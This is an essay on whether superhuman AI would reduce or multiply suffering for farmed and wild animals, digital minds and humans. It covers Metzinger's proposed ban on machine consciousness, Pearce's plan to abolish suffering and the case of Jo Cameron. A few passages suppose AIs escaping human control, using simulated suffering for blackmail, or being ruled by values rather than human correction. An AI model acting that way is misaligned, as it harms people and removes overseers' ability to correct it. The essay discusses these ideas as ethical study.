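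Companies are also already using AI to make factory farms more efficient. Bollard describes software that helped a shrimp producer raise its output per acre by 50%, presumably by crowding the shrimps together, and a system that calculates the best weight at which to slaughter a pig. Some products help the animals. One monitors chickens for distress calls, and another prompts a sow to move when she is about to crush her piglets.

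But better monitoring may allow a farmer to fit more animals into the same shed. If monitoring cut each animal's suffering by 20% and the farmer responded by keeping 50% more animals, total suffering would rise by 20%. Bollard was pessimistic about the near future because the meat industry had quickly adopted inventions that saved money, such as antibiotics, and largely shunned those that mainly benefited animals, such as tests that identify male chicks before they hatch.

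All this assumes that farms survive. Some animal advocates think they can't survive a change as radical as superhuman AI. They argue that if machines compress centuries of progress into a few years, civilisation may soon be taking planets apart for materials, and it would be strange if people were still raising chickens in sheds for food. On this view, the only plausible outcomes are that AI stalls or that it makes factory farming obsolete.

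Lizka Vaintrob and Ben West (2025), in *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare*, come close to agreeing. They stress that they spent only two or three days on the review, but they expect some new technology to replace farm animals as tractors replaced oxen. They therefore advise animal charities to give little or no weight to benefits more than about ten years away. A cost-effectiveness estimate for one charity's work in Poland assumed that companies' animal welfare promises would stay relevant for a median of 37 years. Vaintrob and West reduce this to nine after making a rough allowance for AI.

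Bollard replied to the review with the example of McDonald's, which has promised to use only cage-free eggs. He could imagine people still wanting cheap, convenient food and being attached to the brand even after AI had changed the world almost beyond recognition. He didn't see why McDonald's would drop its promise just because it no longer employed people. West answered that a 40% rise in egg prices is already enough for companies to feel justified in abandoning such promises, so an upheaval of the world order would give them an even better excuse. He also doubted that a society able to run restaurants without people would keep using battery cages when it could find something more profitable, though he admitted that the new method might be even crueller.

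The more radical the change, the less anyone can say about what will replace today's farms. A practice can also continue after it stops making sense. Vaintrob and West point out that the US Department of Agriculture has instructions to buy surplus farm products, so farming animals can bring in money even if nobody wants the meat. A law like that might outlast the demand for meat, especially if AI enforced it. Italy and several American states have already banned the sale of cultivated meat. Lee Wall, a speaker at the symposium, has a strong intuition that the best possible way to produce meat, or something better, involves no miserable animals. Wall thinks the animals' fate depends mostly on whether economic or cultural habits become entrenched.

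Even so, the economic argument makes it more likely than not that a world transformed by AI would have far fewer factory farms. This argument is the strongest reason to expect superhuman AI to help animals, but it applies only to farmed ones.

### Wild animals here and on other planets

Markets create no pressure to help wild animals. Someone would have to decide to help them, know how, and overcome the objections of people who would rather leave nature alone.

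AI could speed up research on the welfare of wild animals. Wild Animal Initiative thinks work it had expected to take 50 to 100 years might take only a few years. Scientists could track small animals by satellite or use microphones that pick up an individual's breathing, and build models that predict how changing an ecosystem would affect the welfare of every animal in it. They might then redesign the ecosystem, for instance with contraception that keeps populations from outgrowing their food, or with the genetic changes Pearce proposes.

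But AI would speed up some parts of the research more than others. An AI can analyse a million hours of video, but somebody has to catch the animal and take its blood to find out which behaviour or hormone indicates distress. Stress hormones alone aren't enough to show distress, since they can rise with pleasure as well as pain. For some years, therefore, AI might produce sophisticated models of wild-animal welfare from very little good data, and an AI that redesigned a forest using those models might easily make things worse.

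People might also forbid a superhuman AI from trying to reduce the suffering of wild animals. According to Wild Animal Initiative, conservationists and supporters of animal rights disagree about much, but both generally believe that wild animals do best when humans leave them alone. A superhuman AI that carried out their wishes would leave forests as they are, including the parasites and starvation.

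Alistair Stewart, another speaker at the symposium, is more hopeful. He says most people feel at least a little sad when they see hyenas eat a baby gazelle alive, and that they could ask a sufficiently powerful AI to stop such things while keeping the beauty and complexity of nature. He admits this may be naive. A speaker called Jo_ objects that how wild animals fare has always depended on how people use land, and very little on what people intend. A society that loved animals might help some of them and still leave land where enormous numbers live badly, whereas a society that cared nothing for them might cover their habitats with solar panels, so that far fewer were born to suffer. Whether the second outcome is better depends on whether the animals never born would have had lives worth living, a question Groff and Ng's corrected model leaves open.

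The worst outcome people fear for wild animals is that humans or their machines take them into space. If settlers made other planets habitable and stocked them with living ecosystems, they could reproduce the suffering of wild animals on Earth many times over. Wild Animal Initiative considers this danger highly relevant to wild animals and possibly the most neglected of the AI-related problems it examines. The risk might depend on where people settle. Settlers on Mars would probably live on the ground and want a landscape around them. Temperatures on Venus are tolerable only high in the atmosphere, so settlers there would live in something like a space station and have less reason to bring wild animals.

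Jo_ puts the chance that an AI beyond human control would spread animals in this way at perhaps 0.1% or less, and thinks an AI friendly to humans would be at least ten times as likely to do it, because humans like nature. Jo_ expects both kinds of AI to be good for animals in most scenarios, but thinks the small chance of a vast increase in wild animals outweighs the rest, so an AI that goes well for humans makes the outlook for animals worse. Jo_ holds this view tentatively and doesn't think anyone should act on it. Tremlett countered that making planets habitable takes extremely capable AI, and the more capable an AI is, the harder it may be to control, so most of the AIs able to do this might already have escaped human control.

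Some participants also worried about animal farms in space. That seems much less likely because, as another participant said, it wouldn't make sense to take a thousand cows on a starship to make cheese.

### Whether the machines would care

If people control superhuman AI, how animals fare will depend on how much people care about them. Hannah McKay, an analyst at the research group Rethink Priorities, listed several ways human prosperity might benefit animals. The most familiar is that secure and wealthy people extend their concern to more creatures. But McKay notes that rich societies have industrialised animal farming at the same time as they have become more concerned about animals. They could afford to end industrial farming now, as Bollard says, but have chosen not to.

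Elif Özdemir, another participant in the debate, suggests that from animals' perspective, humanity already resembles the uncontrolled superintelligence that AI researchers warn about, because it is a clever species that pursues its own goals and overrides animals' most basic interests for small benefits. Since researchers don't assume that a cleverer machine would automatically be kinder to humans, it would be odd to assume that cleverer humans, or machines that do what humans want, would automatically be kinder to animals.

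A superintelligence might work out for itself that animal suffering matters, as a few people in the debate hoped, but an AI can fully understand that an animal is suffering and have no goal that the suffering interferes with. Advocates who doubt that compassion will arise by itself want developers to train AI systems to have it. Bollard looked at the stated principles of six leading AI companies in about 2023 and found that none mentioned animals.

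Vaintrob and West think it would probably be good for AI to care about animals, but they have reservations. Today a farmer who cares deeply about his animals may go out of business because cruelty is cheaper, and AI systems that compete with one another might face the same pressure. An AI with fixed ideas about animals could also do harm. If farming was about to disappear for economic reasons, an AI trained to provide good conditions for hens might keep hens in existence in order to provide those conditions. Vaintrob and West would therefore prefer general moral principles to specific rules about animals such as hens.

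Tremlett and Stewart have a similar disagreement about whether an AI should defer to humans. Tremlett would rather have an AI that accepts correction from humans than one committed to particular values, because he thinks our current values are probably wrong and wants time to improve them. Stewart fears that whoever controls an obedient AI will care less about animals than its developers do, and may never allow better values to replace the ones the AI serves.

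At the end of the week, the votes leaned slightly towards the view that AGI would not go well for animals just because it went well for humans. Few people chose strong agreement. According to a summary that the AI system Claude wrote for the symposium, Simon Eckerström Liedholm of Wild Animal Initiative put the probability that animals would do well if AGI went well for humans at about 30%, and the animal advocate Aidan Kankyoku put it at about 70%. The summary listed Michael Dickens at roughly even odds, although Dickens himself cited about 70% in the thread.

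Part of the disagreement is about what it means to say that if AI goes well for humans, it will go well for animals. Peter Wildeford distinguished two readings. The claim might mean that whatever makes AI good for humans also makes it good for animals. He doubted this, because he saw no particular reason to expect an AI trained to imitate the values of 2025 to develop better ones. Or it might mean that if humans do well, for whatever reason, animals will probably do well too. He found this more plausible, because a rich, high-tech society is likely to abandon factory farming.

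Jim Buhler rejected both optimism and pessimism. He argued that there are many considerations on each side, any one of which could reverse the conclusion, and that everyone is certainly missing some. Even someone who knew them all would have to weigh them by gut feeling, and he saw little reason to think the result would be better than chance. He also argued that if AI that goes well for humans ends factory farming, optimists are wrong to count this as a benefit of making AI safe, because an AI that killed all humans would end factory farming too.

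Buhler is right that nobody should make confident predictions here, but he goes too far if he means that nobody should lean either way on any part of the question. There is a definite reason to expect alternatives to meat to become cheaper, and it doesn't depend on hunches about the distant future. The total effect on suffering is hard to predict because wild animals far outnumber farmed ones and could become more numerous still.

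### Minds that nobody has built yet

A superhuman AI could relieve the suffering of every animal on Earth and still increase total suffering if it created enough new minds that suffer. Sotala and Gloor describe three ways this might happen.

An AI might build other AI systems to work for it. Pain probably evolved because it is useful for steering behaviour, and it may be the simplest way to do so. If it is also the most efficient way to control software workers, a superintelligence indifferent to suffering would have a reason to use it, but might have less reason to give those workers pleasure. Sotala and Gloor cite a psychological theory in which negative emotions trigger specific responses, such as fleeing from danger, while positive emotions encourage people to play and to build skills and friendships. Workers that already have everything they need for their jobs may not need to do these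 things, so their lives could contain a great deal of distress and very little joy.

The superintelligence might also run simulations. To study human psychology, it could create simulated people detailed enough to be conscious, put them in dreadful situations and delete them afterwards. To study evolution, it could simulate the history of life on Earth, including all the hunger and predation. It could also create suffering minds to blackmail someone who cared about them.

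The remaining danger is an AI whose values are nearly right, which could be worse than a complete failure. Suppose its designers teach it a full account of what humans value so that it can promote those things. A small error could make it promote the opposite, or give too much weight to some value that people have held in the past. Sotala and Gloor mention opponents of anaesthesia in Victorian London, who thought it more important to protect women in labour from improper dreams than from pain. An AI that cared nothing for human values would have no reason to do anything so perverse.

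Sotala and Gloor call superintelligence a cure for suffering as well as a cause, because leaving it unbuilt has dangers of its own. Competition could force people to create the most productive minds, whether or not they are happy. Sadists with powerful computers could torture simulated victims for centuries, and companies might fill games with conscious characters for players to kill. A superintelligence with the right goals and enough power could prevent all of this. Sotala and Gloor suggest giving an AI a simple fallback goal that avoids terrible outcomes if its main goals go wrong. But if that goal were reducing suffering, rival AIs could control the AI by threatening to create suffering.

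Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-term future, gives a reason for optimism: almost nobody wants suffering for its own sake, but many people want happiness. If a rich civilisation used even a little of its computing power to create minds with as much pleasure as possible, and pleasure takes no more energy to produce than pain, their happiness could far outweigh the accidental suffering elsewhere. This would satisfy someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally, but not someone whose aim was to end suffering, since the accidental suffering would remain.

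Sotala and Gloor consider such disasters about as probable as human extinction. They describe ways these disasters could happen, but that doesn't establish how likely any of them is. Much also depends on whether computers can be conscious. If Pearce is right that they can't, software workers and simulated victims would feel no pain.

### The case for a ban on conscious machines

Since nobody knows whether Pearce is right, Metzinger (2021), in *Artificial suffering*, calls for a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He regards biological evolution as the first great explosion of suffering on Earth and fears that conscious machines, which people could copy without limit, would cause a second. In Sentience Institute's *Thomas Metzinger on a moratorium on artificial sentience development* (2022), he explained that those who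 want to minimise suffering "should always err on the side of caution".

Metzinger thinks the probability that machines will become conscious, soon or ever, is unknown. He also thinks companies would have a motive to build machines that suffer if suffering made them learn faster. The ban is meant to give scientists time to discover what suffering requires.

Metzinger proposes that suffering requires four conditions together, and *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) uses his proposal to explain why consciousness alone isn't enough. A being that suffers must be conscious, have a conscious model of itself, have states that feel bad, and experience those states as simply real. Metzinger calls the last condition transparency. A person with a toothache may know in theory that her brain constructs the pain, but knowing this doesn't let her step back from it. On his account, a machine that lacked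 any one of the four conditions could not suffer, so engineers could leave out whichever was easiest to leave out.

*Functionally Effective Conscious AI Without Suffering* (2020) takes up this idea and looks for a design that would let a conscious machine function well without getting trapped in its bad states. But pain is useful to animals partly because they can't ignore it, and a machine that could detach itself from all its warnings might not act on them. *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) expresses doubt that a machine could have the benefits of pain without any suffering.

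The philosopher Sander Beckers reaches a similar conclusion about conscious AI by a different argument in *AAAI: an Argument Against Artificial Intelligence* (2018). He observes that people who fear superintelligence assume a machine could have a human mental property, intelligence, to a degree far beyond the human level. If they also believe that machines could suffer, they have no good reason to deny that a machine could suffer far beyond the human level too. Such suffering is in one respect easier to imagine than superintelligence, because two identical minds in torment suffer twice as much as one but are hardly more intelligent.

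Beckers then argues that the risk of extreme suffering in machines differs from ordinary risks because people can rule it out by never building conscious machines. Even curing cancer might have terrible results, for example by saving the life of a future dictator, and no policy can rule out extreme human suffering in the distant future. He also thinks the prospect of extreme pleasure in machines cannot justify the gamble, since few people would press a button that had an even chance of breaking one stranger's leg or healing another's broken leg.

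The difference is less clear than Beckers suggests. Humanity could also rule out all future human suffering by having no more children. Beckers recognizes this but stipulates that any strategy certain to cause human extinction is unacceptable. If that is because human lives are valuable despite the suffering in them, someone could say the same about the lives of conscious machines.

*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) objects that Metzinger's argument depends on a category error common in discussions of AI. If machines aren't the kind of thing that can suffer, there is nothing to ban. But a precaution doesn't require proof that the danger is real, and philosophers are far from agreeing that machines can never suffer. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) concludes that research on conscious machines carries significant ethical risks because people are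 poorly equipped to detect suffering in them.

In practice, nobody knows which research to forbid. Without an accepted theory of consciousness, a ban on "knowingly" risking machine consciousness might cover only a few laboratories that announce that aim or, if applied cautiously, every large AI system. A cautious ban could therefore rule out superhuman AI until 2050, and at the present rate farms would kill nearly two trillion land animals in that time. If the AI would have ended farming and felt nothing itself, most of those animals would have suffered because of a ban that was unnecessary to protect the AI.

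### Acting without knowing the direction

None of this affects the rescue version of the argument, which concerns humans now alive. But for someone who wants relief for every sentient being, it isn't enough that superhuman AI could bring it, because the same AI could multiply suffering. Tristan Katz estimated that even if AGI went well for humans, it would have only about a 20% chance of going well for animals, and he called it a terrible gamble.

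Even if we don't know whether AI would help or harm animals, its expected effect on them may not be zero, because the possible losses may be larger than the possible gains. If the two were equally likely and equally large, they would cancel out, and animals would give nobody a reason to welcome or oppose AI. But if all the animal suffering on Earth counts as one unit, the most an AI can do for these animals is remove that unit, while helping to stock ten more planets with the same kinds of animals would add ten. A one-in-eleven chance that it stocks the planets would then cancel a ten-in-eleven chance that it ends all animal suffering on Earth. With a hundred planets, a 1-in-101 chance of stocking them would cancel a 100-in-101 chance of ending the suffering here.

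This calculation can mislead because it assumes that animals would stay on Earth without superhuman AI. Humans might take them to other planets anyway, only more slowly, and a well-designed superintelligence might be the only thing that could stop them. The possible gains are also larger for someone who counts happiness, as Shulman does, because new minds could be happy on the same enormous scale. For someone who counts only suffering, the most any AI can do is remove it, while the amount it could add is almost unlimited, so the people most troubled by suffering have a special reason to fear superhuman AI.

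Uncertainty about whether superhuman AI would reduce animal suffering or add to it also weakens the case against delay. When Bostrom's patients wait, some die who might have been saved, and a delay would likewise harm animals if superhuman AI were sure to help them. But if it is just as likely to add a given amount of suffering as to remove it, a year's delay does them no harm on average, and anything people learn in that year about how to make the better outcome more likely is a gain. Even if the odds are somewhat in the animals' favour, a delay may be worthwhile if researchers use it to find out what wild animals feel and which machines could suffer, and if developers can then build the findings into the AI.

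## Can suffering be removed while lives go on?

Pearce has a plan for ending suffering while life continues, which he calls the abolitionist project. Nobody can carry it out yet, though one woman in Scotland seems to live something like the life he describes. Many people think a life without grief or struggle would be missing something, even if it were possible.

### Gradients of bliss

If Pearce is right, superhuman AI is unlikely to end suffering just by making the world richer and healthier. In *The Abolitionist Project* (2007), a talk on his website HedWeb, he argues that everyone has a partly inherited set-point, a level of well-being around which their mood fluctuates for life. Good or bad luck moves people away from it only temporarily. He sees no evidence that people with eternal youth, unlimited wealth and superintelligence would feel much better on average than hunter-gatherers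 did, unless someone also altered the brain's reward system.

He overstates this when he says people paralysed in an accident are typically no less happy six months later. In 2007 the psychologist Richard Lucas found, using surveys that followed people for years, that severe disability permanently lowers life satisfaction. Still, many rich and healthy people are miserable, and a cure for ageing would extend their lives without relieving their misery.

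Pearce considers three ways of changing the brain itself. Wireheading, which stimulates the pleasure centres with electrodes, would give constant bliss that doesn't fade with use. But someone who feels equally wonderful whatever happens has no reason to eat, learn or look after a baby, so wireheads would soon die out. Better drugs might work, but he doubts that even keen abolitionists want to medicate every child from birth. He therefore prefers editing the genes that set pain thresholds and mood. He takes as his model hyperthymic people, a small minority who are energetic, productive and nearly always very happy.

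Differences in feeling would still guide behaviour. If touching a hot stove feels like −8 and leaving it alone feels like +1, adding 20 to both gives 12 and 21. The gap is still nine points, so a person who wants to feel better will still take her hand away. Pearce calls such a system gradients of bliss. Someone who prefers Mozart to Beethoven could still prefer Mozart, and anxiety or guilt could have "functional analogues" that serve the same purpose without feeling nasty.

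But some choices would change. Suppose a dull life is worth 1 point a day and an exciting one is worth 3. Someone who cared only about pleasure would accept up to a 67% chance of immediate death to exchange the dull life for an equally long exciting one. If both lives gained 20 points a day, she would accept only up to about 9%. People who were always blissful would have far less reason to gamble on anything dangerous, including superhuman AI.

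Pearce wants to add happiness as well as abolish suffering, though he thinks abolishing suffering is more urgent. Astral Codex Ten's *Profile* of the Far Out Initiative, a group inspired by his work, quotes him asking why anyone would "lock in" mediocrity when they could lock in sublimity. If every experience were exactly neutral, there would also be no gradients of feeling, so people would need something other than feelings to guide their actions.

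Pearce thinks people's weak benevolence would be enough to extend the project to wild animals if technology made helping them almost free. Most shoppers, he says, will pay a penny more for free-range eggs, but sales fall sharply if the difference is 20 pence. He overlooks people who object to interfering with nature at any price. The biology is also much harder than for humans, because a gazelle that felt only a slight dip in bliss at the sight of a lion would still have to run as fast as a terrified one. Metzinger doubts that even a superintelligence could free wild animals from suffering.

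### What pain does for a body

Pain makes people pull away from things that injure them, rest an injured part while it heals, and avoid the same danger next time. Pulling away can begin without pain, since a spinal reflex starts to move a hand off a hot stove before the person feels anything, but no reflex stops someone from walking on a broken ankle.

People with congenital insensitivity to pain, a group of rare inherited conditions, can bite their tongues, break bones and burn their skin without noticing, as Superinteressante's *DNA de mulher que não sente dor tem alterações* explains. Cox, Reimann and colleagues (2006), in *An SCN9A channelopathy causes congenital inability to experience pain*, traced one form to a gene that pain-sensing nerves need to fire. They had heard about a boy in Pakistan who put knives through his arms and walked on burning coals for an audience. He died in his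 early teens after jumping off a roof. Six other children with the condition had all injured their lips or tongues by biting themselves when small, and two had lost a third of the tongue.

These children show that deleting pain without replacing it would be a disaster, but they don't refute Pearce, who wants to put another warning signal in its place. That signal would have to be hard to ignore. If losing nine points of bliss feels dreadful to someone used to 21, she is suffering, and her true position is below zero. If it only feels less wonderful, she may leave her hand on a hot stove for another second or two. Pearce suggests that people could leave dangerous jobs to implants or artificial limbs that react to damage without feeling it. That might work for a hand on a stove, but it is harder to see how an implant would serve the purpose of loneliness or guilt.

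### Jo Cameron

Jo Cameron, a 66-year-old woman in Inverness, had a thumb operation that patients normally find very painful. She took nothing stronger than paracetamol afterwards and rated her pain at zero. Her doctors referred her to geneticists, and *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) reports their findings. She had also broken her wrist and had many dental procedures without painkillers. Scotch bonnet chillies gave her a "pleasant glow". At 70 she scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and she said she had never panicked, even in a recent road accident.

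Cameron has a common variant of the gene FAAH, which makes an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a substance the body produces that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. She also has a deletion of about 8,000 DNA letters in a neighbouring gene, FAAH-OUT. Her blood contained 70% more anandamide than the blood of four people tested for comparison, and about three times as much of two related substances. Her son has the deletion but not the FAAH variant, and he feels less pain than usual. Her mother and daughter don't have the deletion and feel pain normally.

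Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues (2023), in *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity*, then investigated how the missing DNA could have this effect. Cutting the same stretch out of one of the two copies in human kidney cells reduced the activity of the FAAH gene by about half. They also grew skin cells from Cameron and four other women. In Cameron's cells, 797 genes were more than twice as active as in the others', and 348 were less than half as active. One of the more active genes makes BDNF, a protein linked to mood. That fits her cheerfulness, but skin cells can't show what happens in her brain, and with one patient nobody can tell which of more than a thousand differences matter.

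The evidence that these two variants explain her case is respectable but thin. *Astral Codex Ten* reports that a Twitter user searched UK Biobank, a large British health database, and found a few people with the same combination and no unusual resistance to pain. This informal check may have missed something, since Cameron's own doctors took 66 years to notice her condition. But there is still good reason for caution about genes and pain, because *NaV1.7, 1.8 and 1.9 mutations linked to painful channelopathies* examined 17 groups of mutations in the same database that earlier research had blamed for pain disorders, and found no clear link with chronic pain or painkiller use.

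Cameron's life is good evidence for one half of Pearce's programme. If the accounts of her are accurate, a person can be almost free of fear and low mood and still be kind, competent and busy. She taught children with special needs, has been married twice and gets on well with her two children.

Her body is evidence against the other half. The blog calls her "totally fine and normal" and says that her wounds heal without scars, but Habib and colleagues found multiple scars on her arms and the backs of her hands. She often smelled her flesh burning before she noticed an injury. The joint in her hip had badly degenerated by the time surgeons replaced it, and it had never hurt. She also forgets words in the middle of sentences. So she has lost the pain without gaining Pearce's substitute for it, and has managed partly thanks to her nose. (The Pakistani children with the SCN9A mutation can't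 smell, so they don't have even that.)

### Copying her

The Far Out Initiative, founded in 2023, set out to give other people and farm animals what Cameron has. In May 2026 it announced that it had abandoned the plan. It explained why in The Far Out Initiative's *An Update [May/3/2026], Companion to The Paradise Engineering Manifesto and The Correction* (2026), which is unusually frank for a page that asks for money. A Pfizer drug that blocks the FAAH enzyme had raised anandamide in people about tenfold, far more than the 70% increase in Cameron's blood, but had failed to relieve knee arthritis. The group also concluded that Cameron's genes had shaped her brain since before birth, and that altering an adult's blood chemistry could not reproduce this.

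This second reason doesn't count against Pearce's preferred method, editing embryos, but it does make the method very slow to test. Someone who edits an embryo has to wait decades to learn whether the adult is happy, and the first people to bear the risk are children who never agreed to it. Pearce replies that all sexual reproduction is an experiment, because parents mix their genes without knowing how the child will turn out. That is true, but billions of births have shown how risky ordinary reproduction is, and nobody knows the odds for edited embryos.

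Farm animals might come first, because the law allows scientists to edit them. In *Knocking Out Pain in Livestock*, the philosopher Adam Shriver (2009) argued that if people are going to keep eating meat from factory farms, they ought at least to use animals edited to suffer less. He distinguished the sensory side of pain, which tells an animal where and how strongly something hurts, from the affective side, which makes the pain bother the animal. Some patients with damage to a brain region called the anterior cingulate cortex say that they still feel pain but that it no longer bothers them. Shriver pointed to mice in which researchers had disabled genes that are active in that region. The mice still reacted to sudden pain but seemed much less troubled by lasting pain.

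Many critics find this repugnant because farmers could improve the farm instead of altering the animal to suit it. That reaction does little for a hen who will spend her life in a cage either way. A better objection is that a hen that doesn't mind a broken bone may still suffer from fear, crowding and frustration. Food Values Research Group's *Guidance Memo on gene editing and animal welfare* (2023) concluded that farmers in low- and middle-income countries were unlikely to use gene editing for welfare soon, and that other measures would better address many of the animals' problems.

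Farmers might also use the change to treat animals worse. In *Lewis Bollard on the 7 most promising ways to end factory farming*, Bollard warns that AI might find ways to push animals' bodies further while keeping them alive. If the animals no longer showed distress, farmers would have one less reason to stop. Shriver's proposal would be an improvement if it removed most of the suffering in a shed and nothing else changed, but it would have to remove nearly all of it before anyone could stop caring how the animals lived.

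### The experience machine and soma

Even if biological means could give everyone a pleasant life, that might not be enough. Robert Nozick gave the best-known reason to think so in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where he imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. Someone floating in a tank with electrodes in her brain would believe that she was writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected most readers to refuse to plug in for life, because they want to actually do things and be a certain kind of person, not just have the experience of it.

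The abolitionist can reply that nobody needs to enter a tank, because a happier novelist would still write a real novel and have real friends. Some of the reluctance to enter one may also come from attachment to the life people already have. When the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine that their present lives were an illusion produced by such a machine, roughly half chose to stay in the machine. But Pearce says that people in the far future might hand all unpleasant and boring work to machines and enjoy uniform bliss, and Nozick's objection applies directly to that.

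A subtler version of the objection also applies to gradients of bliss. Being in touch with reality partly means having feelings that fit the facts. If a man learns that his friend has betrayed him and is only slightly less ecstatic than yesterday, he knows the truth but his feelings don't fit it. Pearce would say that the drop in his happiness is what makes them fit. Whether that is enough depends on whether a person has to feel bad to recognise emotionally that something is bad, and grief is the hardest case.

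Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932) raises the worry that people who can escape unhappiness will accept a bad society. Its citizens take a drug called soma whenever they feel low, and they don't want to change a society that deliberately stunts most of them before birth. An outsider, John, claims the right to be unhappy. Pearce rejects the "shallow, opiated contentment" of Huxley's world. He argues that his own proposal would have the opposite effect, because low mood makes people passive, while happy people explore more and find more things worth doing. Cameron, for example, dislikes Boris Johnson and goes on protests.

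This is a good answer to the charge that happiness makes people docile, but it leaves open who would choose the settings. Any technology that can raise everyone's mood without dulling their judgement could presumably be made to dull it too, and some governments would prefer that. In an exchange preserved on HedWeb, Pearce says people should choose their own upper and lower bounds of well-being. An embryo can't choose, so its parents or the state would choose for it, and the child could adjust the result later only if suitable drugs or treatments existed.

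### Grief

Cameron's first husband killed himself, and she went back to work the day after the funeral. She knew this sounded cold, but told people it wasn't. She said that terrible things happen, and that when you can no longer help one person, you have to help everyone else.

Some people will admire this, and others will feel that she missed something she owed him. The philosopher Dan Moller defends something like the second view in *Love and Death* (2007). Studies show that most bereaved husbands and wives recover much faster than they expected. Moller thinks this is partly regrettable, because people who stop hurting so soon lose a way of grasping how much the dead person mattered to them.

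The abolitionist can answer that people show love mostly while the other person is alive, and that a dying woman seldom wants her husband to be in agony over her. She probably does want him to miss her, and on Pearce's account he would. His well-being might fall from 90 to 60 and stay there for a year. He would think about her, talk about her and keep her letters, but her death would never feel unbearable to him, or even bad.

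That does seem to be a loss, at least for people who love as humans do now, though many bereaved people would gladly accept it when their grief is at its worst. People have confidently defended pain before. Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering* mentions Charles Meigs, a nineteenth-century professor of obstetrics, who called the pains of labour "most desirable". Few people now think that a mother who has an epidural loves her baby less. But the analogy is imperfect, because labour pain isn't about the baby in the way that grief is about the person who died.

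### Difficulty and purpose

Gwen Bradford argues in *Achievement* (2015) that difficulty is part of what makes an achievement valuable. A world without suffering could still contain achievements, because difficulty takes effort and effort doesn't have to hurt. A chess player can work as hard as she can for five hours and enjoy nearly all of it. Pearce expects his blissful descendants to be "high-achievers" whose productivity may far exceed ours. Nietzsche remarked that what doesn't crush him makes him stronger, and Pearce replies that long periods of misery mostly make people give up. That is a fair point about long periods, but it applies less to short ones. A climber who could not have been disappointed has also arguably taken less of a risk.

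Superhuman AI is a more serious threat to achievement than happiness is. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) imagines a "solved world" in which machines do everything better than people. He thinks people would lose more than paid work, because whatever they tried to accomplish, there would be an easier way to get the result. They could take a pill instead of exercising and have knowledge put straight into their brains, and a robot might be a better parent.

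Bostrom begins his defence of such a life with pleasure, which he thinks sceptics undervalue. People could also experience beauty and understanding, and do things for their own sake. They could give themselves purposes by setting goals that rule out the easy way, as golfers do by using a club to get the ball into the hole. Other purposes would remain because they require a particular person, as when you have promised to visit your grandmother's grave. He also distinguishes feeling bored, which technology could cure, from living a life that really is boring, which a permanent good mood would only conceal.

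Playing golf would give people less purpose than curing malaria, and some would feel the loss unless someone altered their minds to prevent it. But it would be perverse to keep malaria so that someone could have the satisfaction of curing it. If superhuman AI made human effort unnecessary, people would lose these purposes even if plenty of suffering remained, and Pearce's programme would at least make them happier.

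### Agony or every bad feeling

Nearly all of these objections concern grief, disappointment, fear and effort. None gives a reason to keep the pain of a kidney stone, a severe depression or being eaten alive. Someone could therefore support abolishing agony while wanting to keep milder bad feelings. On Pearce's scale from −10 to +10, that might mean removing everything below −4.

Pearce wavers on whether all suffering should go. He says that no experience should fall below zero, but elsewhere his target is involuntary suffering, and if people choose their own lower bounds, a widow could decide to keep her sorrow. In *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, Gloor gives great weight to reducing suffering, but he wants a future with "comparatively little" of it rather than none. He thinks it would be uncooperative to deny people the fear and aching muscles that come with rock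 climbing, and he compares complaints about traces of suffering in utopia to a spoiled child's complaints about the colour of a new car.

The medical work supports the same view. Kauno diena's *Kaip palengvinti žmonių kančias?* quotes James Cox, one of the geneticists who studied Cameron, asking where to draw the line between ending chronic pain and removing a vital warning system. The Far Out Initiative now hopes to use focused ultrasound to calm the brain circuits behind chronic distress while leaving responses to real danger alone. It has yet to show that this works, but the aim is easier to defend than its old one. Animals are a harder case, because a wild animal can't choose its lower bound, and a deer doesn't value its fear the way a climber might.

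### What superhuman AI would add

Biologists can't yet say for certain why Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman, feels no pain. A superhuman AI might work out how thousands of genes together affect mood, predict the side effects of changing them, and design a warning signal that people would heed but that wouldn't make them suffer. It might also find treatments that could change an adult's brain as Cameron's genes changed hers during development. In Metzinger's more cheerful scenario, a benevolent superintelligence changes our minds in a way like this and leaves us alive.

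Faster research wouldn't remove every delay. Unless the AI could simulate a human life accurately, someone with the new genes would have to reach 50 before anyone knew how the genes affect a person of that age. A simulation that accurate might itself suffer.

Before the AI could decide which feelings to keep, its designers would have to choose how it learns human ethics. Gloor argues that there is no uniquely correct way to teach a machine this. If it learns from what people actually choose, it can never conclude that they are biased in favour of grief. If it works out what they would want after more thought, it has to resolve the contradictions in what they want now, and its designers would have to choose among many ways of doing that.

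Asking people afterwards wouldn't help much either. Anyone whose set-point has risen to bliss is likely to be pleased with the change, whether or not it was a good one. People who have never felt that way may also judge it unfairly, because they are too attached to their sorrows. Even if an AI correctly predicted that most people would be appalled at the idea of losing grief but delighted once it was gone, someone would still have to decide which reaction should count.

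## Does suffering matter more than happiness?

Most people would agree with Pearce, at least in some cases, that ending suffering is more urgent than adding happiness. For example, a nurse with one free hour should spend it on the patient in agony, even if a healthy man in the waiting room would enjoy her company.

Suffering-focused ethics is the family of views that give reducing suffering priority over creating happiness. On the mildest of these views, suffering counts for somewhat more than happiness. On the most extreme, happiness counts for nothing, so someone who believes that has no reason to prefer a flourishing world to an empty one.

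### The appeal for help

Part of what Popper called suffering's appeal for help lies in the experience itself. A man with a kidney stone wants the pain to stop at once and needs no explanation of why it should, while a man reading in his garden may be missing some greater pleasure without minding.

Popper also objected to the utilitarian view of pain as a negative quantity of pleasure, which enough pleasure can cancel. In a passage that Ord quotes in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, Popper wrote that pain cannot be outweighed by pleasure, "and especially not one man's pain by another man's ...". The last part is the most persuasive. A gladiator doesn't benefit from the crowd's enjoyment the way a patient benefits from painful surgery that saves his leg.

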